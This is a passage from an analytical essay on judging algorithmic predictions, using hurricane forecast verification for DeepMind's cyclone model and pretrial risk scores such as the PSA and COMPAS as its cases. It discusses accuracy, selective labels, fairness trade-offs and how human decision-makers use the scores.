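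*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average error of two-day forecasts in the Atlantic was 191.0 nautical miles for the baseline, 49.2 for the Center's official forecast and 41.4 for a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.) The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (191.0 − 49.2)/191.0, or 74 per cent, and the DeepMind model's was 100 × (191.0 − 41.4)/191.0, or 78 per cent.

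Forecasting skill, measured against the baseline, can rise even in a season when errors grow. In 2025 the Center's three-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speeds were off by 15.8 knots on average, 45 per cent more than over the previous five years. An unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that were strengthening very fast, and the baseline's error grew by 65 per cent. The Center's skill therefore rose from 43 per cent to 50.

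Other rules prevent inflated scores. The Center compares models only on the same set of forecasts, because a model with no forecasts for the difficult storms would otherwise look better than one that covered them. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so the comparison excludes those storms for every model. The Center also scores only model output that forecasters could have used at the time. The main American weather model finishes its run about an hour after the official forecast is due, so the Center scores an adjusted version of the previous run. When forecasters issue an extra forecast because a storm has behaved unexpectedly, the Center still scores the original one.

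### How the AI models did

Conventional weather models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and they run much faster. When DeMaria (2024) tested early AI models with the Center's verification procedure, new versions were "appearing almost monthly". In June 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) launched an experimental model that predicts a cyclone's track, intensity and size up to 15 days ahead. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the Center began using AI models in its operations later that month. The Center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that it first tested them with its partners.

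These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from the report by Cangialosi and colleagues:

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic: European physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Atlantic: American physics-based model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
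| Atlantic: number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: number of forecasts | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had 15 to 18 per cent less error than the official forecast at one to three days, roughly the same error at four and slightly more at five. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage came at longer lead times, with 27 per cent less error at four days. It beat both physics-based models at every lead time in the table, although the European model was almost as good at five days in the Atlantic.

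Its wind speed forecasts were less impressive. In the Atlantic they were about as accurate as the official ones, with the same average error of 14.6 knots at three days. In the eastern Pacific the official forecasts were more accurate at every lead time.

The model has done at least as well in 2026. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry writes in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, its track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30 per cent lower than the official forecast's at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were again only about as accurate as the official ones. The best wind forecasts came from HCCA, a Center tool that combines several models and corrects each for its past biases.

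DeepMind's model achieved this against official forecasts that were already strong. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every forecast length in 2024, the last season before AI models entered operations.

A paper in *Nature* in August 2026 reports an even larger advantage over other models. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's own account of the paper, the model's three-day forecasts of storms in 2023 and 2024 were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Cangialosi, Martinez and James Franklin, the former Center official who compiled Lowry's figures, helped write the paper, so the people who score the model have also worked with the company that makes it.

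That makes outside checks valuable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of some 50 forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. The team, from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, measured how much probability each model had assigned to the place where the storm actually went. DeepMind's model did better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and its range of outcomes did not match the real uncertainty. The wind result looks worse than the Center's, perhaps because the team took wind speeds from the model's coarse global map, whereas the version built for cyclones also predicts a storm's maximum wind directly.

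Success at one task does not guarantee success at a closely related one. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (Lowry, Local 10, 2026) reports that the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed no skill in predicting wind speed. An agency that had checked only the track forecasts could have trusted the model to predict which storms would become dangerous. The centre has since trained a second system to correct the first one's errors. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (ECMWF) reports that the corrected forecasts matched leading models on 2025 storms kept out of the training data.

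### What forecasters still do

A specialist at the Center writes the official forecast after looking at all of these models, so the Center has not delegated its forecasts to any of them. In 2026 the Center also added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. The official forecast therefore depends partly on the AI model it is compared with, and the comparison shows how much forecasters gain or lose by departing from the model's output, not how well they would do without it.

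In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times, which contradicts Hogsett's description of the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model.

The Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts stable. A model's forecast can swing back and forth with each run, and a county that has started moving hospital patients can't change its plans every six hours. Forecasters therefore shift the official track gradually until they are confident that a change is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around, and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The tradeoff is reasonable, but it means that average error doesn't measure everything the public wants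 from a forecast.

Forecasters also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm does not do this. Over the three seasons to 2025, forecasters detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models available to them did, although most of that period predates the AI models.

Hogsett answers with a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI will replace the forecasters, because no model is perfect and experts have to understand each one's weaknesses. This is a good argument for employing experts to test and compare models, but a weaker one for letting them adjust every track forecast. Those adjustments could be justified only if they made the forecast more accurate or more useful.

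### Why this is unusually good evidence

Few public agencies could compile a record like this one. There are hundreds of forecasts a year, and within days anyone can see the outcomes in satellite images. The National Hurricane Center chose its accuracy measures long before DeepMind had a model to submit, and it applies them even when the results reflect badly on it. For example, it reported that it missed its 2025 target for two-day Atlantic track errors, 52 nautical miles, by 1.4 nautical miles. It also publishes the individual errors of its official forecasts going back to 1970, so outsiders can check its calculations.

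A hurricane forecast does not change the storm's path, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the run that makes it fail. The National Hurricane Center can therefore run two forecasting methods side by side and score both against the same outcome, which a pilot on benefit claims cannot do. Decisions also don't hide the outcome, as they do when a court jails a defendant and never learns what that person would have done if released. Nor can a weather model detect that it is being tested and perform better as a result.

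The record has one weakness. The Center draws up the best track itself and, by its own account, smooths out small wobbles, so a position can be five or ten miles from where the storm was. This hardly matters for two-day forecasts, which have errors of around 45 miles. But at 12 hours, DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic was 0.8 nautical miles, which is too small to mean much.

### What a short record cannot show

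The number of forecasts makes the record look longer than it is. The 135 two-day Atlantic forecasts from 2025 cover only about eleven storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. A model could score very well for a season because it happened to suit two or three long-lived storms. This may be why DeepMind's advantage came at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other.

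A few seasons are enough to estimate a model's average error fairly well, but they provide much less information about rare disasters, such as a forecast so wrong that a city gets no warning. If a model's true rate of such failures is *p*, the probability that it handles *n* independent storms without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* storms with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

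A model that forecasts 100 storms without a disastrous failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 storms without a failure, which is more than 200 years of Atlantic storms at about 14 named storms a year. Using storms from every ocean helps, but not enough. The 2025 sample of Chalumeau and colleagues had 53 storms, and even a perfect record would allow a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

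The same limit applies to the forecasters and the physics-based models, although their worst mistakes have had many more seasons to show up. Checking whether forecasts are physically realistic can partly make up for a short record. Chalumeau and colleagues, for example, checked whether stronger winds went with lower central pressure in the AI forecasts, as they do in real storms. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to make storms too weak, the relationship matched their reference data well. This suggests that the models have learned something about how hurricanes work, which is some reason to trust them in a storm unlike those in the record, although it does not establish how often they would fail.

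### New versions and a changing climate

Even a long track record covers only one system, and AI developers replace their systems often. DeepMind used one version for the 2025 hurricane season, put an updated one into operation that October, and released WeatherNext 3 in 2026. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on storms from 2024, using a copy trained on data through 2023. The copy Google runs was trained on data through June 2026. It has had a six-week live test, which covered measures such as temperature, wind and rain but not cyclones.

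Retraining on more data probably does no harm and may well help. The training data also had to be updated because in May 2026 the European centre changed the system that produces the model's starting conditions. But WeatherNext 3 also changed the model's design. Its track and intensity errors were slightly smaller than its predecessor's, but its range of possible wind speeds and storm sizes was more often too narrow. Rasp and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted past cyclones too closely. A forecaster who looked only at average error would have seen an improvement and missed the increased overconfidence.

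A model's record carries over best to its next version when the developer repeats the same training method and each version does well on storms it has not seen. Hugging Face's *weathernext cyclones* page lists three versions of DeepMind's 2025 model, with training data ending in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each for use on the following year. Consistent success across such versions is evidence that the next one made the same way will also do well. When the design changes, the agency needs a new comparison on the same storms, covering every property of the forecast it relies on. Physics-based models also change, and the Center already reviews which models go into its consensus aids before each season.

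The weather may also change. Chalumeau and colleagues cite studies in which AI models did poorly on record-breaking weather, and climate scientists expect a larger share of cyclones to be intense as the planet warms. A model that learned from past storms could fail on stronger ones. Their own results are more encouraging, since DeepMind's model beat the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. But they tested storms from 2025, and the results may not hold in the climate of 2040.

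A changing climate could also distort the skill score. The CLIPER5 baseline for the Atlantic uses data on storms from 1931 to 2004. If future storms behave less like those, the baseline's errors will grow and every model will appear more skillful, even if none has improved.

### From the forecast to the evacuation order

In the United States, state and local officials, not the Center, order evacuations, and they need more than a forecast to decide. The standard rule for this choice is the cost-loss rule, which weighs expected harms much as the threshold for refusing a grant did. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the storm hits, and *p* the probability that it hits. Acting costs *C* whether or not the storm hits, and not acting has an expected loss of *pL*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

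Suppose a coastal county has 30,000 residents, and an evacuation would cost $500 each in travel, lodging and lost wages, or $15 million. If residents stay and a dangerous storm surge arrives, 20 will die. The buildings will flood either way, so they don't count towards *L*. An official who values preventing a death at $10 million puts *L* at $200 million, and the threshold is 15/200, or 7.5 per cent. Another official uses $3 million, which makes *L* $60 million and the threshold 25 per cent. If the forecast chance of a dangerous surge is 15 per cent, only the first official orders an evacuation.

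They agree completely about the weather but disagree about how much expense and disruption it is worth imposing on 30,000 people to prevent 20 deaths. That is a value choice, and estimating *C* involves others. Five hundred dollars is an inconvenience to some households but a month's food to others, so an official who gives extra weight to the poor will arrive at a higher cost and a higher threshold. The official might instead pay for buses and shelters, which changes who bears the cost.

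The rule also affects how the public should judge the official afterwards. If the first official orders an evacuation every time the chance is 15 per cent, about 85 of every 100 evacuations will prove unnecessary. That would be a terrible record for a forecast of where storms will go, but here it follows from the official's own values. Residents who think this is too many false alarms are objecting to the threshold, and a more senior meteorologist is no better placed than they are to say what it should be.

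Accuracy still matters to this decision, but the rule depends on the probability being right, and a small average track error doesn't guarantee that. If a model's range of outcomes is too narrow, it might put the chance of a surge at 5 per cent when such surges follow 15 per cent of the time. The first official would then leave people in place even though the official's own values favour evacuating them. For an evacuation, the overconfidence that Rasp and colleagues found is therefore more serious than a slightly larger average error. The Center sizes the circles in its forecast "cone", its published measure of uncertainty, so that two-thirds of its official errors from the past five years would fall inside them. For two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2026, the radius is 62 nautical miles.

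As forecasts improve, more probabilities will be close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the two officials will disagree about fewer storms. But large evacuations have to begin days before landfall, when the probability for any one county is often still low and thresholds of 7.5 and 25 per cent can lead to different orders.

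## Bail decisions: judging an algorithm when some outcomes are never seen

Bail decisions, like hurricane warnings, depend heavily on prediction, but a court can check its predictions only for the defendants it releases. This makes it much harder to find out whether an algorithm would decide better than judges.

### The decision and the score

In the United States, a judge or other court officer decides soon after an arrest where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, order detention, or set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit with the court before leaving jail. People who can't raise the money stay in jail. The judge has to weigh the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

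Many courts give the judge a risk score to help with this. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions used one. A prominent example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning these results into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation, so the PSA is decision support.

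*Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), points out that most of these tools are simple formulas, though people often call them AI. Their accuracy is moderate. A common measure is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to misbehave than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One survey of six pretrial tools found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

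That may still be better than people manage without help. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got the same result when, as in the original, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, which judges rarely get so quickly, the algorithms did clearly better than people. But the participants saw a list of relevant facts, whereas a judge also sees the defendant, hears the lawyers and reads the police report. This extra information could make the judge's predictions better or worse.

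### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of an algorithm with real judges. It uses records of about 750,000 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. State law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so there was a single outcome to predict. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to estimate each defendant's risk of not returning from facts such as age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

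Court records show whether defendants missed court only if a judge released them. If a model would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have missed court, so researchers can't simply count how many of the model's choices would have done so. This is the selective labels problem. A researcher could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. This would make the model look better than it is if judges jailed people because of signs of risk missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

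Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. The courts assigned cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. Here is how the comparison works with two imaginary judges who each see 100 defendants:

1. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court.
2. The strict judge releases 80 people, and 14 of them miss court.
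3. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk. They send these ten to jail on paper, which leaves 80 released, as with the strict judge.
4. The records show what all 90 really did. If six of the ten missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did, which is two fewer than under the strict judge.

The researchers never have to guess an outcome here, because they only simulate jailing more people and never simulate releasing anyone from jail. The model did better than the real strict judges. Those judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing the next riskiest people after those whom lenient judges had jailed.

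To simulate a release policy for the whole city, Kleinberg and colleagues also needed outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. They tried several assumptions about how risky these people were. In the published simulation, the model could cut crime, by which they mainly mean missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They also found that the model could make these gains while lowering the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

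A city cannot have both gains in full. If judges now jail 1,000 people and 100 of those they release miss court, the city could still jail 1,000 people and have about 75 missed court dates, or jail 581 and still have 100. It could also choose a mixture in between. The model's predictions cannot determine which option is best, because that depends on a value judgment about how many people it is worth jailing to prevent one missed court date.

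The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the model's recommendations and that nothing else would change, including whom police arrest and how released defendants behave. It also assumes that the judges were trying to achieve what the researchers measured. If a judge releases a risky defendant who would lose his job in jail, the simulation counts the release as a mistake, but the judge may not. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by looking at employment, marital status, race and type of crime. The gains held up, but the researchers could not check for every reason a judge might have.

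The researchers' explanation of the judges' errors makes the result more believable. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions. It did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general policy without their day-to-day inconsistency.

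The case for replacing judges altogether is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Using an algorithm only where judges made such errors improved decisions. Whether letting it make every decision was an improvement depended on how one weighed jailing against misconduct.

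### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

A score can also be accurate on average yet treat groups of people differently. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined COMPAS scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new arrest within two years, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants.

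Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. These figures were correct, and so were the ones Northpointe was replying to.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Her argument uses four quantities:

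- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people labelled high-risk among those who do not reoffend.

Northpointe was defending equal PPV, and ProPublica was complaining about unequal FPR. The tool correctly labels a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the wrong labels make up *p*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing this by 1 − *p*, the fraction who do not reoffend, gives

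FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs, and PPV, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal unless the tool never labels anyone high-risk by mistake. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups, and that each group has 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
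| Others labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Someone in the first group who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the damaging label as someone like them in the second group, although the label is equally reliable in both. The county could cut the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent while keeping PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 per cent.

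In Broward County, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some conflict of this kind was unavoidable. The formula applies no matter who attaches the labels, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge leaves the conflict in place and makes it harder to see.

More accurate predictions would reduce the number of people who suffer from this, but they would not determine which kind of equality matters more. A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to object to a higher chance of jail because others in the same group reoffend more often. The base rates are also open to dispute, because "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and even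 a tool that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce that difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had referred to his high COMPAS scores and the company kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. But it held that a score must not determine a sentence, and that reports containing one must warn judges about its limits, including the secrecy of the formula and doubts about its treatment of minorities. The ruling therefore lets judges use scores as support but not delegate sentencing to them. It did little to help defendants contest their scores, because Loomis could check the facts that went into his score but not how the formula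 weighed them. A general warning also doesn't help a judge work out how far to discount a particular score.

### What judges do with a score

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated judges who always follow the algorithm, whereas a 2011 Kentucky law required judges only to consider a risk score when setting bail. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, as judges went back to their old habits.

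Stevenson's own paper, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), covers more than a million cases and is more discouraging. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose. Kentucky had hoped to release more people without reducing public safety, which the New York simulation later suggested was possible. Because Stevenson compared periods before and after the law, other changes may have contributed, but the fading effect fits her explanation that judges stopped paying attention. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who also studied sentencing in Virginia, conclude that the effect of these tools depends crucially on how judges use them.

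The wording that accompanies a score also affects decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which Kentucky judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed a recommendation can put some of the blame on it if a released defendant commits a crime. Whoever sets the cut-off between "release" and "bail" therefore influences who goes to jail, and choosing that cut-off is a value judgement.

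When judges override a recommendation, they might be correcting the algorithm's mistakes or adding their own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines which they do, using data from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more misconduct, but this may only mean that she is more lenient. The paper therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70 per cent of defendants, it compares their misconduct with that of the 70 per cent who have the lowest scores. Any remaining difference in misconduct reflects skill at prediction. To estimate outcomes for people the judge had jailed, the paper relies, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates.

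Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently by making good use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to unhelpful facts such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release.

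A law that requires a human to review every recommendation would therefore improve decisions by a few of these judges and worsen decisions by most of them. The skilled judges are hard to identify in advance. Angelova and colleagues found that the two groups had similar political affiliations, experience and release rates. The only clear difference was that skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and since only about six of the 62 judges in the study were skilled, even this could be a coincidence. A court would have to track each judge's overrides long enough to distinguish skill from luck.

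Pressure from voters doesn't seem to improve bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and then went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed.

Automation bias does not seem to be the main problem here. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence that courts rely too much on algorithms, and in Virginia the recommendations influenced judges less over time. Judges may be unusual among public officials because they have high status and don't have to explain each override to a manager. A benefits clerk with a daily quota may behave very differently.

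### The Dane County trial

All of this evidence comes from observing what courts did. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers instead ran a randomised trial of the PSA, the first of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, the court officer at a defendant's first hearing, received the score in a random half of cases. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

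*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The scores changed commissioners' decisions. Of the defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, commissioners released 45 per cent without cash bail when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they didn't. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group with scores had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in the group without scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores also made no detectable difference to missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial disparities.

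A separate paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, September 2025), compares how well the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the score, and the score alone would classify defendants. It uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The two errors it counts are imposing cash bail on someone who would have had no new arrest if released without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who then has a new arrest.

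Researchers can't count unnecessary bail directly, because they never see whether a person given bail would have reoffended if released without it. For the first two deciders, randomisation lets them calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing the total. The two groups of defendants are alike, so about the same number in each would reoffend if released without bail. If commissioners set bail for 250 of every 1,000 defendants with or without the score, but the number who are released and then reoffend falls from 150 to 140 when they see it, the 250 given bail must include ten more people who would have reoffended. They must also include ten fewer who would not have, so unnecessary bail falls by ten.

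The score made no significant difference to either kind of error. This table shows how the recommendations and the decisions compared:

| | Commissioner without score | Commissioner with score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release without bail | 510 | 543 |
| Score recommended bail, commissioner released | 195 | 162 |
| Score recommended release, commissioner set bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose bail | 149 | 173 |
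| Total | 943 | 948 |

Seeing the score raised agreement from about 70 to 75 per cent. It hardly affected how often commissioners set bail, which was about a quarter of the time in both groups.

No court in the trial let the score decide alone, but researchers can still test it using the first column of the table. Where the score and the commissioner agreed, the result would have been the same. In the 195 cases where only the score recommended bail, the commissioner released the defendant, so the outcome is known. In the other 89 disagreements, the score recommended release but the commissioner imposed bail, so the outcome of release is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the score, using both groups to narrow the range. Even in the best case, the score alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did. Among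 non-white defendants its total error rate was also higher, although the score does not use race.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked how much worse unnecessary bail must be than releasing someone who reoffends for the commissioner to be a better choice than the score alone. As with the evacuation thresholds, the answer depends on how the two errors are weighted. For new arrests, the commissioner was clearly better when unnecessary bail counted at least 1.78 times as much as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, the data didn't show which was better. An earlier version of the paper puts this threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

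They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the facts about each defendant that the PSA uses. It too recommended far more unnecessary bail than the commissioner imposed. This is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable, but a better model would have only those few facts to work with.

These results seem to contradict those from New York and the mid-Atlantic city, where algorithms beat most judges, partly because the studies measured different things. The Kleinberg and Angelova studies compared judges and algorithms at equal release rates, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis evaluated the recommendations as issued, and the county's rules recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, far more than commissioners wanted. A score that ranks people well will still produce a lot of unnecessary bail if the county sets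 the cut-off too low. A court using the system would face that fault, but the county could fix it by raising the cut-off without changing the formula.

The PSA may have ranked people poorly in Dane County as well. Griffin and colleagues found that defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Their other explanation for the lack of effect is that cash bail did little. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would have misbehaved if released without bail but not if they had to post it. The rest would have acted the same with or without cash bail, so even perfect predictions could have changed very few outcomes. Griffin and colleagues call both explanations best guesses.

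The study's design could also have hidden some of the effect. The same commissioners handled cases with and without scores, and what they learned from the scores may have influenced their decisions in the other cases, making the two groups of cases more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how different ways of assigning scores to cases could change the measured effect. Giving scores to only some commissioners would avoid the problem, but in a county with few commissioners, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the scores from differences between the commissioners.

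### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a similar trial that researchers from the same group ran in four Utah counties. Utah judges made the first bail decision online from a written file, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the documents the judges saw, including the officer's account of the arrest. Having these documents provides another way to deal with selective labels. If the data include everything a judge knew, researchers can more safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants whose files looked the same.

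The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. When the PSA recommended release without bail in Utah, judges who hadn't seen the recommendation still imposed bail or detention about 80 per cent of the time. Among judges who had seen it, this fell to 72 per cent. Overall, the share of defendants released without bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 per cent. The PSA uses the same scoring formula everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Because the PSA's effect depends on these rules and on the judges, a study in one county can't establish that it makes bail decisions harsher or more lenient in general.

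Whether the Utah judges did better with the score depends on how much harm one assigns to each result. Imai and colleagues varied these assumptions and found that the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. Depending on the assumptions, the evidence favours judges with the score, favours judges alone, or is unclear.

Imai and colleagues also criticise the idea of a risk score. Each defendant belongs to one of four types. Some would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Some would reoffend only if released without bail, so bail prevents a crime. Others would reoffend only if they had to post bail, perhaps because time in jail cost them a job. A risk score predicts what happens if the court releases someone without bail, so it gives the same high score to someone whom bail would deter and to someone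 who would reoffend either way, although bail is useful only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" based on what would happen under each possible decision. They have not built one, and it would be harder to test than a risk score because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail.

### Accurate predictions with little to act on

Wisconsin's schools had a similar problem, but without selective labels, because they could eventually see whether each pupil graduated. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades to predict the risk of dropping out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of data and found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk, but they could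 not reliably distinguish its effect on graduation from zero. Their estimates are consistent with a gain of a few per cent.

The likely reason is that nobody had decided what the predictions were for. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. A teacher who learned that a pupil was at high risk might have had no tutor or counsellor to offer. Perdomo and colleagues also found that the state could have targeted help about as efficiently using only pupils' schools and districts, so sending extra money to the schools with the most dropouts might have done as much good as scoring every child.

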